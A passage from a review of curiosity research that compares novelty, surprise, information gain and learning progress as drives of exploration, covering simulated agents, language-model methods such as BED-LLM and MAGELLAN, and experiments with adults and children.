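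When an agent watches a television showing random images, its reward for true information gain should fade once it knows the odds. Yet *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) lists agents that seek information gain among those often distracted by this "noisy TV". The reward fades if the agent's hypotheses include the television's true odds and its approximation to the posterior is good. If either condition fails, the images may keep changing its beliefs, just as a fair coin keeps rewarding an agent that is certain the coin is biased. Seeking novelty doesn't reliably prevent this either, because, as Pathak and colleagues point out, almost every image of white noise is one the agent has never seen before.

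### Six rewards in generated worlds

When an agent uses neural networks, it is hard to tell whether it explores badly because of its reward or because the networks approximate that reward poorly. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using simulated worlds of only 100 states, small enough for agents to record exactly where every action had led and use those records to plan.

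A program generated each world as a branching maze and turned some states into rooms of four types. A sink room has many one-way connections leading in, so agents easily fall back into it, while a source room has many leading out. In a random room, actions lead to unpredictable neighbouring states, and a neutral room has no special features. The main comparison used five classes of world, one for each type of room and a mixed class with one room of each type. Gruaz and colleagues ran each agent for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each class.

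They measured success by how many states the agent had failed to visit, the error in its estimates of where actions lead, and how unevenly it had spread its visits. The agents differed only in which of six intrinsic rewards they sought. A longer run of 10,000 steps in the mixed worlds showed the long-term effect of each reward.

| Reward | What earns it | Eventual behaviour in mixed worlds |
|---|---|---|
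| Novelty | Reaching rarely visited states | Visits all states almost evenly |
| Surprise | Transitions the agent thought unlikely | Spends much of its time in the random room |
| Information gain | Changes in the agent's predictions | Drifts towards acting at random |
| Empowerment | States that offer many predictable options | Stays in familiar places, usually the sink |
| Maximum occupancy | Unlikely transitions and varied actions | Resembles surprise, with more random movement |
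| Successor-predecessor exploration | States that are hard to reach from most others | Approaches even visits, but more slowly than novelty |

Surprise and information gain differ in the random room. Suppose an action leads to one of four neighbouring states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 100 times and reached each state 25 times. Another try will produce roughly 2 bits of surprise, as will every later try. But the information gain from that next try is only about 0.0002 bits by the formula that Gruaz and colleagues use.

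The formula used in the simulations compares the agent's predictions before and after an observation, whereas realised information gain compares its beliefs about the odds. A learner who knew from the start that only those four states were possible would still expect to gain about 0.02 bits of information about the odds from the next try. Both quantities approach zero, but the one in the simulations does so much faster.

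The best reward depended on the world. In neutral worlds, agents seeking novelty, surprise or information gain discovered states about equally well. In worlds with a sink, novelty worked best, because agents seeking surprise or information gain tried every available action, and many of those led back to the sink. In worlds with a source, an agent had to visit the source room repeatedly to build an accurate model, and the novelty-seeking agent avoided that room.

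The shape of the maze also mattered. In another set of worlds, Gruaz and colleagues arranged the 96 states outside a small sink room either in a line or as a branching tree. Novelty was among the best rewards when the states formed a line, but among the worst for discovery and model accuracy when they formed a tree. A novelty-seeking agent sometimes chose an action it had learned would lead to a rarely visited state over one it had never tried, and so missed whole branches.

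They then varied the number of rooms, their size and the amount of branching to create 135 classes of world, with 100 worlds in each. Averaged over all the worlds, information gain was the best of the six rewards for discovering states and for model accuracy, while novelty was best for visiting states evenly. Information gain does worse on evenness because it disappears once the agent has learned the world. The agent then wanders at random, and in a world with a sink it spends most of its time in the sink.

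Mixing the two rewards avoided this weakness. With equal weights on novelty and information gain, agents came close to the best result on all three measures across the 135 classes. To compare classes, Gruaz and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best single reward in each class scored 0 and the worst scored 1. In some classes a mixture scored below 0, so it beat all six single rewards.

The same pattern appeared when there was a reward to find. Agents seeking information gain did best when the reward was present from the start, and when it appeared after 2,000 steps and they were told where it was. In the second case, an agent with a good model could plan a direct route. Agents seeking novelty did best when the reward appeared late and they weren't told, because they were still visiting every part of the world. Agents that mixed the two goals, with three-quarters of the weight on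 information gain, were close to the best in all three cases.

These results may overstate how well each reward would work for a real learner. Gruaz and colleagues tuned the randomness of each agent's choices separately for every combination of reward, measure and class of world. The agents also had perfect memories. In a large world, an agent with a neural network may lose much of the advantage of information gain because it has to estimate the information gain, which these agents could calculate.

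The simulations also show how easily an experimenter could confuse surprise with information gain. When Gruaz and colleagues calculated all six rewards for an agent that was moving at random and still learning, the correlation between surprise and information gain was at least 0.87. Both are high for an action the agent has never tried and low for a familiar action with a predictable result. They come apart mainly for familiar actions with random results, so an experiment needs plenty of those to tell which reward someone is following. (One experiment with people, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), uses random outcomes for this purpose.)

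*Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (Meng and Cui, 2026) combines a bonus for prediction errors with a bonus for rare combinations of state and action. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, the agent explored much more efficiently than agents using Pathak's reward or the random network, but it was not consistently better on the car-in-a-valley task. Noise can still earn a bonus because the method rewards prediction error rather than information gain. The method relies on the rarity bonus falling as the agent keeps returning to the same place.

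### Language models

Large language models make some of these calculations easier because they can propose hypotheses in words and assign probabilities to answers before they are given. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses these abilities to choose questions. In a game of twenty questions, the program collects candidates for what the other player has in mind, proposes some questions, and asks the one with the highest expected information gain.

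If eight animals are equally likely, a question that separates four of them from the other four is worth 1 bit, and a question that picks out a single animal is worth 0.54 bits. "Is it cute?" is worth nothing if the player is equally likely to answer yes or no whatever the animal is, because the answer is then like a toss of coin B. Choudhury and colleagues' method did substantially better than simply prompting the language model to ask good questions, and than other strategies for choosing them, both at twenty questions and at working out a user's preferences. The method calculates expected information gain, in Lindley's sense, from the language model's probabilities, so it will choose poor questions if those probabilities are wrong.

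*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses learning progress to decide what a language-model agent should practise. The agent faces a very large set of goals described in words, and trying each one often enough to measure progress would take too long. Instead, it learns to predict its chance of success at each goal, using goals with similar meanings to make predictions about those it has rarely tried. It favours goals where its predicted success is changing. Earlier methods needed either many more attempts or an expert to sort the goals into groups. In the paper's tests, only MAGELLAN let the agent master the whole set of goals as the set changed. Progress in performance differs from information gain, because an agent could learn a lot about why it fails at a goal without becoming any more likely to succeed.

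Other researchers add curiosity bonuses when they train language models to reason. The usual training rewards a model for correct final answers, and the model may settle too early on a narrow range of solutions. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds one bonus for responses to which the model assigned low probability, and another when several estimates of how well a response will do differ. Compared with standard training, the method raised scores on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, by about three points.

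The first bonus is a form of surprise, but it rewards improbable outputs from the model rather than improbable observations of the world. A model could earn it by writing something odd and learn nothing, although the reward for correct answers limits this. The second bonus is closer to MAX, because estimates trained on enough similar responses should come to agree. But these estimates predict how much reward a response will earn, so the bonus directs the model towards uncertainty about its score rather than towards information about the problem.

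## Do people choose what they can learn most from?

Psychologists study what guides people's exploration by letting them choose what to look at or practise, then checking which of several formulas best predicts each choice. The main studies disagree on the best predictor, which has been learning progress, uncertainty, novelty or expected information gain, depending on the task.

### Choosing what to practise

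In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues showed 382 adults four families of cartoon monsters and asked them to guess which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature, such as the size of a flame, determined the answer. The second family also varied in an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the computer picked each monster's food at random, so there was nothing to learn. Everyone tried each family 15 times and then made 250 more guesses, choosing a family before each one.

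The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. These people spent 37% of their guesses on the random family, more than on any other. The remaining 186 had no goal except to finish. They spent 33% of their guesses on the easiest family and 23% on the random one, but only 52 of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of those who expected a test.

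These totals give little sign that people seek progress, since the participants who were trying hardest to learn spent the most time where they could learn nothing. But people can only discover that a family is random by trying it, so the order of their choices matters too. Ten and colleagues therefore modelled each person's choices from one guess to the next, using

value = a × success rate + b × learning progress

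where both quantities come from the person's last 15 guesses in a family. Learning progress is the size of the difference between the success rate in the first 10 of those guesses and in the last 9. The higher a family's value, the more likely the person is to choose it. The weights a and b differ between people, and someone who likes hard families has a negative a.

The researchers compared the models using AIC, a score that measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each extra parameter. The model with both quantities had an average AIC of 492, compared with 693 for a model of random choice. This means it typically assigned a probability of about 0.38 to the family the person chose, while random choice assigns 0.25. It also had a better AIC than the models with only one of the two quantities for 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of the others. On average, its AIC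 was about 22 points lower than that of each person's next-best model.

So recent changes in performance help predict what people choose, but that doesn't mean most people seek progress. When Ten and colleagues rescaled the weights to lie between −1 and 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 in the group that expected a test and 0.08 in the other, with standard deviations above 0.6. Many participants must therefore have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave a family when their performance in it was changing.

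The measure of progress is also the same whether performance rises or falls. Ten and colleagues chose it partly so that a learner would return to a family they had begun to forget. But success rates also rise and fall by luck, so a person guessing blindly in the random family would appear to make about 14 percentage points of progress on average, while a person who had mastered a family would appear to make none.

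The stronger evidence comes from people whose choices depended mainly on progress. They were less inclined to choose the random family over the hardest learnable one than were people who favoured families where they made many mistakes. By the end, 64% of them had mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the other group. Following progress seems to have helped them, although people who learn quickly may also find progress easier to notice.

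### When people leave and what they pick next

A person who follows learning progress should leave an activity when progress slows and pick the one where they expect the most progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* tested these predictions separately. In this experiment, 55 students tried to guess where three characters hiding behind a long hedge would reappear. They could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for a correct guess. One character's positions were widely scattered around a centre that seldom moved. Another stayed close to its centre, but the centre moved often. The third was in between.

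The researchers used a model of an efficient learner to estimate the error in each student's guesses, and defined progress as the drop in error from one guess to the next. For each standard deviation of extra progress, the odds that a student would switch characters fell by about 12% (95% confidence interval 4% to 20%). Novelty had no clear effect on when students left a character, but it influenced which one they chose next more than expected progress did, with odds ratios of 2.39 and 1.27 respectively (1 would mean no influence). The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

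Expected progress in this model is the size of the last error minus the error the learner expects next time. It is therefore greatest for a character that has just appeared unusually far from where the learner predicted, which is also when surprise is greatest. The analysis did not include surprise as a competing explanation, so surprise may account for some of the effect of expected progress.

An earlier experiment by Baranes and colleagues (2014) had found no effect of progress. They offered people 64 games of varying difficulty and asked them how much they had improved and how much more they expected to improve. The answers did not predict which games people chose next, possibly because people respond to their progress without being able to report it accurately. People tended to move from easier to harder games and to prefer games they had not played.

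Young children have similar preferences to the students. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 102 four-year-olds play a touchscreen game with hiding characters. The children chose characters that were more novel and offered more learning progress, and those more interested in progress learned better. But a preference for novelty may have little to do with learning at this age. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* separated how new an option looked from how uncertain children were about it, and found that a new appearance alone increased exploration. The proposed explanation is that new things capture young children's attention automatically.

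In all these experiments, progress meant an improvement in performance or prediction. *Guiding Curiosity* (2026) compared this kind of progress with information gain in 56 children aged three and a half, who played freely and without instructions with three specially designed toys. The researchers modelled the children's play to estimate both quantities as it unfolded. The two were only weakly correlated. Improvement in performance predicted the children's engagement with all three toys, while information gain predicted it with only one.

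The weak correlation is unsurprising because finding out how a toy works doesn't necessarily make a child better at using it. The difference in predictive power is harder to interpret. A researcher can score a child's performance just by watching, but must also guess which hypotheses the child has in mind to calculate information gain. If the guess is wrong, information gain will be a poor predictor of play even for a child who is seeking information.

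### Ratings of curiosity

People may choose an activity for reasons other than curiosity, such as enjoying success. In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin and colleagues instead asked people how curious they were. Participants watched miners dig in one of two mines and find either gold or rocks. On 30% of trials, a bandit stole any gold and left rocks, so participants who saw rocks could not be sure whether the mine or the bandit was responsible. After each of 50 outcomes, 101 adults rated from 0 to 100 how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened.

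Learning the answer would reveal what the bandit had done this time and give some information about how often the mine produces gold. Liquin and colleagues calculated the expected information gain about each, the participant's current uncertainty about the mine, and how surprising the outcome was. They measured surprise as the gap between the outcome and what the participant should have expected, either allowing for the bandit or ignoring him. A second experiment tested 99 adults with sequences of outcomes taken from the choices of people who had played the game themselves.

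| Share of the variation in curiosity that each quantity explains alone | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain about the bandit | 16% | 27% |
| Expected information gain about the mine | 31% | 22% |
| Surprise, ignoring the bandit | 15% | 8% |
| Surprise, allowing for the bandit | 0.1% | 5% (more surprise, less curiosity) |
| Uncertainty about the mine | 3% | 2% |

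All the quantities together explained 33% of the variation in the first experiment and 31% in the second. Without the others, the two kinds of expected information gain together explained 32.5% and 30%. Surprise made a small contribution of its own, and after controlling for the other quantities, more surprise went with more curiosity in both experiments.

This is the most direct support for the idea that curiosity follows expected information gain. However, knowing whether the bandit intervened would remove all uncertainty about the bandit, so the expected information gain equals the current uncertainty. Liquin and colleagues point out that they therefore cannot tell whether people were responding to expected information gain or to uncertainty.

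Another difficulty is that gold rules out the bandit, who would have taken it, so both kinds of expected information gain are zero after gold. After rocks, the uncertainty about the bandit is always high. In the first experiment, one mine had a 70% chance of producing gold and the other 30%. For someone who has learned these odds, rocks leave 0.98 bits of uncertainty about the bandit at the better mine and 0.96 at the worse one. So if participants were simply more curious after rocks than after gold, much of the correlation would appear without their calculating anything. That cannot be the whole explanation, because expected information about the mine varies more from trial to trial, and it predicted curiosity even after Liquin and colleagues allowed for the other quantities.

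The participants also could not look for the answers. Their ratings show which questions interested them, but not what they would have given up for an answer.

### Simpler rules than information gain

Two studies tested whether people who are trying to learn use a rule that is easier to calculate than expected information gain.

In *Self-Directed Learning Favors Local, Rather Than Global, Uncertainty*, Markant, Settles and Gureckis (2015) asked students to learn which of three television channels different antennas received. Each antenna was a circle with a line across it, and the circle's size and the line's angle determined the channel. On each trial, a student designed an antenna, judged how likely it was to receive each channel, and then saw the answer. Each antenna always received the same channel, so the outcome had no irreducible uncertainty, and the expected information gain from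 testing an antenna was therefore the entropy of the student's prediction.

An antenna that might equally well receive any of the three channels has an entropy of 1.58 bits. One that clearly does not receive the first channel, but might equally well receive either of the others, has an entropy of 1 bit. A student who maximises information gain should therefore test the antenna with three possible channels. Markant and colleagues compared this with a "local" rule, which scores an antenna as

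1 − (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two likeliest channels. Both antennas score 1, so a student who follows the local rule has no reason to prefer the more informative one. They also tested the opposite tendency, a preference for antennas whose channel the student already felt sure of.

The local rule best fitted 32 of the 57 students in the analysis, expected information gain fitted 17 best, and the preference for certainty fitted 8 best. Students best fitted by the local rule were also more successful. Of these 32 students, 23 learned to classify the antennas to the required standard, compared with 9 of the 17 best fitted by information gain. These groups are small, but a separate analysis of the individual tests also found that successful students more often chose antennas that were uncertain between two channels.

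For an ideal learner, the local rule is less efficient because each test rules out fewer hypotheses. Markant and colleagues suggest that it suits people because it breaks a complicated problem into parts, much as a scientist varies one factor at a time. An answer may also be easier to use when it decides between two clear expectations. But their evidence depends on the students' own probability judgements, and they discarded about a third of these because the student had barely moved the cursor from its random starting point.

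In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy tested people on a task that relied more on memory. The 194 participants explored four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards, to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour. At each step they were offered two of the tables, chose one, and turned over a card there. After a random number of cards, they took a test that paid 25 cents for each correct answer. Exploring earned them nothing, so the best they could do was prepare for the test.

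The researchers compared three rules for choosing a table: pick the one with the highest expected information gain, the one you are most uncertain about, or the one where you have seen the fewest cards. Uncertainty predicted choices best. Contrary to the third rule, people tended to choose tables where they had already seen more cards, because they kept returning to tables where the decks were hard to tell apart. The preference for uncertainty was moderate. By the fitted estimate, someone choosing between a table they knew nothing about and one they were sure of would pick the unknown table about two-thirds of the time.

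Expected information gain is the learner's current uncertainty, H(h), minus the uncertainty expected after the next card. A rule that picks the most uncertain table uses only the first term, and this can change the choice very early on. Suppose a learner has seen no cards from one table and one orange card from another. In the model of belief that Abir and colleagues used, the learner's uncertainty about which deck has more orange cards is 1 bit for the untouched table and 0.918 bits for the other, so the uncertainty rule favours the untouched table. But a card from that table would reduce uncertainty by only 0.082 bits on average, while a card from the unopened deck on the other table would reduce it by 0.093 bits. A learner who maximises information gain would therefore go back to the table they know better.

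Once people's combined uncertainty about the two tables passed about 1.85 bits, out of a possible 2, they began to prefer the table they knew better. About a fifth of all choices were above this threshold. Abir and colleagues think people preferred the better-known table to save effort, since comparing two things you know almost nothing about is hard. They could not test this directly, but they found that people also tended to repeat their last choice, and made these repeat choices faster.

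They treat the avoidance as harmful to learning because it slows the flow of information. But in the example above, the combined uncertainty of 1.92 bits is past the threshold, and the better-known table is more informative. Some of the avoidance may therefore have been good strategy, though the test results suggest that not all of it was. People who avoided uncertainty more when it was high did better on the test, but they were mostly the same people who sought it more the rest of the time. Among people equally inclined to seek it, those who avoided it more did worse.

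### Searching a random region

Familiar options with random results are the best way to tell information gain from surprise, but none of the experiments so far included many of them. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi and colleagues built an environment to address this problem, a human version of the noisy television. Participants saw each of its 61 states as a picture with three disks below it, and clicking a disk took them to another picture. Their task was to find a goal picture five times, and the three goal pictures were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. They did not know how many pictures there were or how the pictures were connected.

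Six of the pictures formed a path to the goals, with one correct disk at each step. Two others were traps, and their only exit led back to the start of the path. The other 50 pictures formed a random region with no rewards. A disk on the fourth picture of the path led to one of these 50 at random. Inside the region, two of the three disks led to another random picture and the third led back to the path.

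The path nearly always ended at the same goal, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The researchers varied this goal's value between participants. Of the 57 in the analysis, 21 found 2 francs there, 19 found 3 and 17 found 4. After the first search, those who had found 2 francs had a good reason to look for something better, while those who had found 4 had none.

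During the first search, participants learned to avoid the traps but not the random region. The share of their time spent there rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half of the search to the second. In the four later searches, people who had found less money spent more of their time in the region. The 2-franc group showed no sign of searching less from one search to the next, and some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region, although they had nothing to gain. Getting lost does not fully explain these visits, because 30 of the 57 participants could afterwards draw the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

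Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models of how people chose. In all four, the person seeks money, and in three the person also seeks novelty, surprise or information gain. As in the random rooms that Gruaz and colleagues simulated, surprise stays high in the random region while information gain fades. Novelty falls slowly because the visits are spread over so many pictures. After 100 steps in the region, a person has seen each picture only about twice.

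The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the remaining third, rotating the groups. Novelty-seeking was the best model for most people, and information gain came second. The novelty model also came closest to reproducing 43 summary measures of behaviour, such as the share of time in the random region. Given what a participant had done so far, it predicted the next click correctly more than 40% of the time in the first search and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. The improvement does not measure the effect of novelty, because the model also includes the pursuit of money and many people knew the way to the goal by the last search.

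The model has 27 fitted parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it more as a summary of thousands of choices than as a theory of how people think. They say they cannot be confident that it reflects the real mental process. They also note that their participants were searching for a goal, so the result may not apply to exploration without a reward. The participants could act on the randomness, like someone changing channels, so the experiment does not show that people would watch a screen of static.

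The random region also contained 50 of the 58 pictures that were not goals, so it was a sensible place to look for the two remaining goals. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it was rational for the 2-franc group to keep searching, but think the group spent too long in the region. On this view, the time the 4-franc group spent there is better evidence of a preference for novelty, because no goal was worth more than the one they had found.

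### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different sets of explanations, so a quantity that won in one often had no chance to win in another.

| Study | Explanations compared | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Ten and colleagues | Success rate, learning progress, both | Both together |
| *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* | Learning progress, novelty, random switching | Progress for when to leave; novelty, then progress, for what to pick next |
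| *Guiding Curiosity* | Progress in performance, information gain | Progress for all three toys; information gain for one |
| Liquin and colleagues | Surprise, uncertainty, expected information gain | Expected information gain, partly identical to uncertainty |
| Markant and colleagues | Expected information gain, local uncertainty, certainty | Local uncertainty |
| Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy | Expected information gain, uncertainty, number of past observations | Uncertainty |
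| Modirshanechi and colleagues | Novelty, surprise, information gain, no intrinsic reward | Novelty |

Only the study of toys compared learning progress with information gain. Ten and colleagues checked whether familiarity could explain their results, and found that success rate and progress still mattered. But they warn that in a task like theirs, familiarity depends entirely on a person's past choices. Someone who tends to repeat choices for any reason will therefore appear to prefer familiar options, and someone who likes to switch will appear to prefer novel ones.

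The structure of the task affects which rules a person can follow. Someone who has guessed the food of dozens of monsters from one family has a record of successes and failures, and can notice improvement. Someone who has seen a picture in the random region twice has no such record, but can easily tell that the picture is unfamiliar. Studies conflict on whether children explore more or less widely as they grow older. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* similarly suggests that the findings may differ because the tasks vary in complexity and in where they place information and rewards, and because children's prior beliefs change with age.

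Studies also differ in how they measure learning. Ten and colleagues measured progress over 15 guesses, while the experiment with the hedge measured it from one guess to the next. The result for information gain depends even more on how researchers model the learner. The random region has 100 disks, two for each picture, and each can lead to any of 50 pictures. A person who concludes that all these disks work the same way soon has nothing more to learn, but one who treats each disk as a separate question could keep gaining information for hours. If the researchers' model makes the wrong assumption about this, a person who seeks information could look like one who seeks novelty.

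People also had different reasons to explore. In the experiments with antennas, decks and random pictures, they had a test to pass or money to find. The results that count most against expected information gain therefore come from people seeking useful information, and many psychologists would not call that curiosity. The students at the hedge, the children with the toys and the participants whom Ten and colleagues gave no goal were closer to being curious in the usual sense, but none of those experiments tested expected information gain by having people choose between options. Liquin and colleagues tested it, but with ratings instead of choices.

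### Do people calculate information gain?

These experiments give little reason to think that people calculate expected information gain exactly when they choose what to explore. In the tasks that allowed a comparison with an easier rule, the easier rule usually explained people's choices better. But the easier rules often lead to similar choices, because uncertainty is part of the formula, the local rule is based on uncertainty between two possibilities, and a novel option is often one that a person has not yet learned about. People could therefore gather information fairly efficiently without calculating how much they expect to gain. That would fit the view that curiosity exists because it leads to learning, but it would count against the view that the brain uses the formula.

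Group averages can also hide people whom the best overall model describes poorly, including some who do something close to the full calculation. Expected information gain best described 17 of the 57 students who tested antennas, and the weights that Ten and colleagues estimated for progress ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative.

A better test would use choices for which the formulas give different answers, such as the choice between coin A and the new coin. It would offer no reward and would include novelty and uncertainty among the possible explanations. Researchers would also ask people for their predictions during the test, instead of assuming what each person believed.

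## What are the objections to treating curiosity as learning progress?

Learning progress helps predict some of the choices people make in experiments. The learning-progress hypothesis is the stronger claim that people explore because they find improvement in their own predictions rewarding. Critics have raised several objections to this claim, and some of them also apply to information gain.

### The missing formula

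The robot that Oudeyer and colleagues built compared its recent errors with earlier ones, so a rise in errors counted as negative progress and made it move away from the task. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the learner should instead explore more when errors rise, because the task may have changed or the learner may have begun to forget it. They would therefore reward the size of any change in performance, whether up or down. Their comment, in the *European Journal of Neuroscience*, responds to the review by Poli and colleagues, which measured progress as a change in prediction errors over time.

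In the example of the swapped coin, coin A lands heads three times. Someone then replaces it with a coin that usually lands tails, and the new coin lands tails five times in a row.

| After the swap | First tail | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss (bits) | 3.31 | 3.19 | 2.47 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Progress, with sign | −3.14 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 1.47 | 0.71 |
| Progress, absolute value | 3.14 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 1.47 | 0.71 |
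| Realised information gain (bits) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

If learning progress keeps its sign, the learner gets its largest penalty at the first hint that there is something new to learn. Realised information gain avoids this penalty because it is a divergence, which is never negative. But it responds slowly, since one tail barely changes the beliefs of a learner who is 729 to 1 sure that the coin favours heads.

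Chartouny and colleagues cite three experiments in support of using the absolute value of learning progress. Collins and Koechlin (2012) found that people made exploratory responses 5% of the time while a task was stable. The rate rose to 40% three or four trials after the task changed, then slowly fell back to 5%. Stahl and Feigenson (2015) found that infants explored objects more, and learned more about them, when the objects had surprised them. Sayalı and colleagues (2023) gave people sums of varying difficulty, and absolute progress explained their behaviour and pupil size significantly better than signed progress did.

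Only the experiment with sums compares the two formulas. When a task changes and someone's usual response stops working, they have to try other responses whether or not they are curious. The infants' behaviour fits absolute progress, surprise and information gain equally well.

Absolute values also count chance changes in accuracy as progress, as they did for people guessing blindly about the random family of monsters. A longer record reduces the problem, but the learner has to wait longer to measure its progress. If a learner guessing the tosses of a fair coin compares its accuracy over the last ten guesses with its accuracy over the ten before, its absolute progress averages about 18 percentage points. Comparing blocks of 100 guesses lowers this average to below 6 points, but the learner then needs 200 guesses before it can measure any progress.

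Poli and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. A defender of the signed formula could argue that something else, such as surprise, keeps people at a task that has suddenly become harder. In the table, signed progress turns positive at the second tail, so the learner only has to persist for one more toss.

The dispute over the sign is part of a wider disagreement about how to measure learning progress. Chartouny and colleagues list four measures that researchers use: the fall in prediction errors, the absolute change in the percentage of correct answers, the absolute change in competence at a goal, and the change in the precision of the learner's internal model. They conclude that there is no standard formula and that experimenters should compare the candidates on a single task. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) proposes another measure, based on how a neural network's parameters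 change during training, and treats learning progress as an abstract target for which all the existing measures are proxies.

Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) give the best defence of the learning-progress theory in *The Curious U*, a review of theories about why people are most curious when they know something but not everything. They agree that the learning-progress theory specifies no single mechanism, but argue that progress has a clear meaning once someone says what the learner is trying to maximise, because progress is then the gain in that quantity. This is a reasonable account of the concept, but it doesn't make the hypothesis easy to test. If researchers don't choose a measure in advance, they can always blame the measure when a prediction fails. That is harder to do with information gain because its formula is fixed, although researchers still have to decide which unknown the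 person cares about and what the person believed beforehand.

### Curiosity about single facts

Someone who watches the last episode of a series to see how it ends doesn't expect to become better at predicting anything. In *Episodic curiosity for avoiding asteroids*, Holm, Wadenholt and Schrater (2019) call this desire to know what happened "episodic curiosity". They designed a computer game to separate it from the desire to improve.

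Players steered a spaceship away from approaching asteroids. Each asteroid was visible for 0.4 seconds, and the player then chose left or right. The ten kinds of asteroid had different colours and textures, and some were much harder to avoid because they came from almost straight ahead. After steering, a player could look at the cockpit to find out whether the ship had escaped, but this paused the game for a second. Each of the 43 players made 800 choices, so a player who always looked would need 40 minutes instead of about 27.

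Players who wanted feedback only to improve, or to find out how good they were, should have asked for it less often as they learned. Holm and colleagues found some sign of this in roughly the first 100 trials, when performance was improving. Players had little left to learn after that, yet the overall rate of requests did not change reliably across the eight blocks of 100 trials.

What did predict requests was uncertainty about the latest outcome. Holm and colleagues calculated this from how often each player avoided each kind of asteroid. A player who succeeds half the time has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the ship has just escaped, and one who succeeds 95% of the time has 0.29 bits. On average, the share of trials on which players asked was

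request rate = 0.12 + 0.28 × bits

which gives 40% for the first player and 20% for the second. The pattern was not universal. For 24 of the 43 players, the correlation between requests and uncertainty was higher than chance would plausibly produce, and one player showed a strong tendency in the opposite direction.

A supporter of learning progress could say that the players kept forgetting how good they were and so always had something to learn. Holm and colleagues reply that such players should be less likely to ask just after receiving an answer. But players were about twice as likely to ask about a kind of asteroid if they had asked the last time it appeared. This may partly be because players who ask often account for many of the cases in which someone has just asked. The steady rate of requests over 800 trials is stronger evidence.

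People will also endure worse than a second's delay to learn a fact of this kind. Hsee and Ruan (2016) studied people clicking pens that might shock them, and *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites their work as evidence that curious people will accept shocks to get information. Knowing which pens give shocks doesn't improve any skill people are likely to need again.

One could reply that these people did learn something, since they learned the state of one pen or the outcome of one manoeuvre. This reply works for information gain, because the unknown in the formula can be a passing state, but it doesn't work for learning progress. If a player already knows that she avoids a certain asteroid three times in four, feedback gives her 0.81 bits about each outcome. But it doesn't help her predict the next one, so her prediction error stays the same and her learning progress is zero.

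Someone could save the hypothesis by counting the drop in the learner's uncertainty about the latest outcome as progress. But progress would then be the same as information gain, and it would lose its main advantage, because the learner would again have a lasting reason to watch noise such as the green box's random animals. Holm and colleagues accept this consequence for episodic curiosity and predict that a lottery with no stakes might captivate people.

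A more modest defence is that progress explains only one of two kinds of curiosity. Ten and colleagues discuss the psychologist Jordan Litman's distinction between curiosity as a feeling of interest, as when someone browses for a new series, and curiosity as a feeling of deprivation, as when someone needs to know how a series ends. Litman and his colleagues found that people prone to interest were more curious about trivia questions whose answers they didn't know, while people prone to deprivation were more curious about questions whose answers were on the tip of their tongue. This defence fits the asteroid game, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the claim that curiosity in general is a drive for progress.

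One experiment that Ten and colleagues cite is a problem for information gain too. A computer drew one prize from each of two lotteries, and the participant stood to receive the sum. The 257 participants could see the average and the spread of the prizes in each lottery and could ask to see one of the two prizes early, but nothing they did could change either prize. To learn as much as possible about the total, they should have asked about the lottery with the wider spread. Most leaned that way, but 185 of them also leaned significantly towards the lottery with the higher average prize.

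The average prize in a lottery doesn't affect how much someone can learn by seeing the result. Adding 100 points to every prize, for example, leaves the number of bits unchanged. The experimenters suggest that people enjoy anticipating a good prize more once they are certain of it. In a version with losses, about half the participants tended to seek the result of the lottery with the smaller average loss, as if to avoid dwelling on bad news. The participants were seeking information they could not use, which is how many experimenters define curiosity, though someone could deny that this preference counts.

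### Curiosity at first sight

People can be curious about a trivia question as soon as they read it, before they have made any progress towards an answer. Ten and colleagues acknowledge that existing models measure progress only after it has happened. Even the algorithms that estimate progress in new situations extrapolate from progress in similar ones.

The usual reply is that curiosity responds to the learning a person expects, which they can judge before learning anything. Liquin and Lombrozo (2020) found that people were more curious when they thought further exploration was likely to teach them something, even after allowing for novelty, surprise and uncertainty. But participants estimated their own expected learning, and being curious about a question may make people expect to learn more from the answer.

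People could also use simpler cues to estimate how much they will learn. Berlyne thought that curiosity depends on conflict between possible responses, which Ten and colleagues express as

curiosity ∝ average strength of the responses × their entropy

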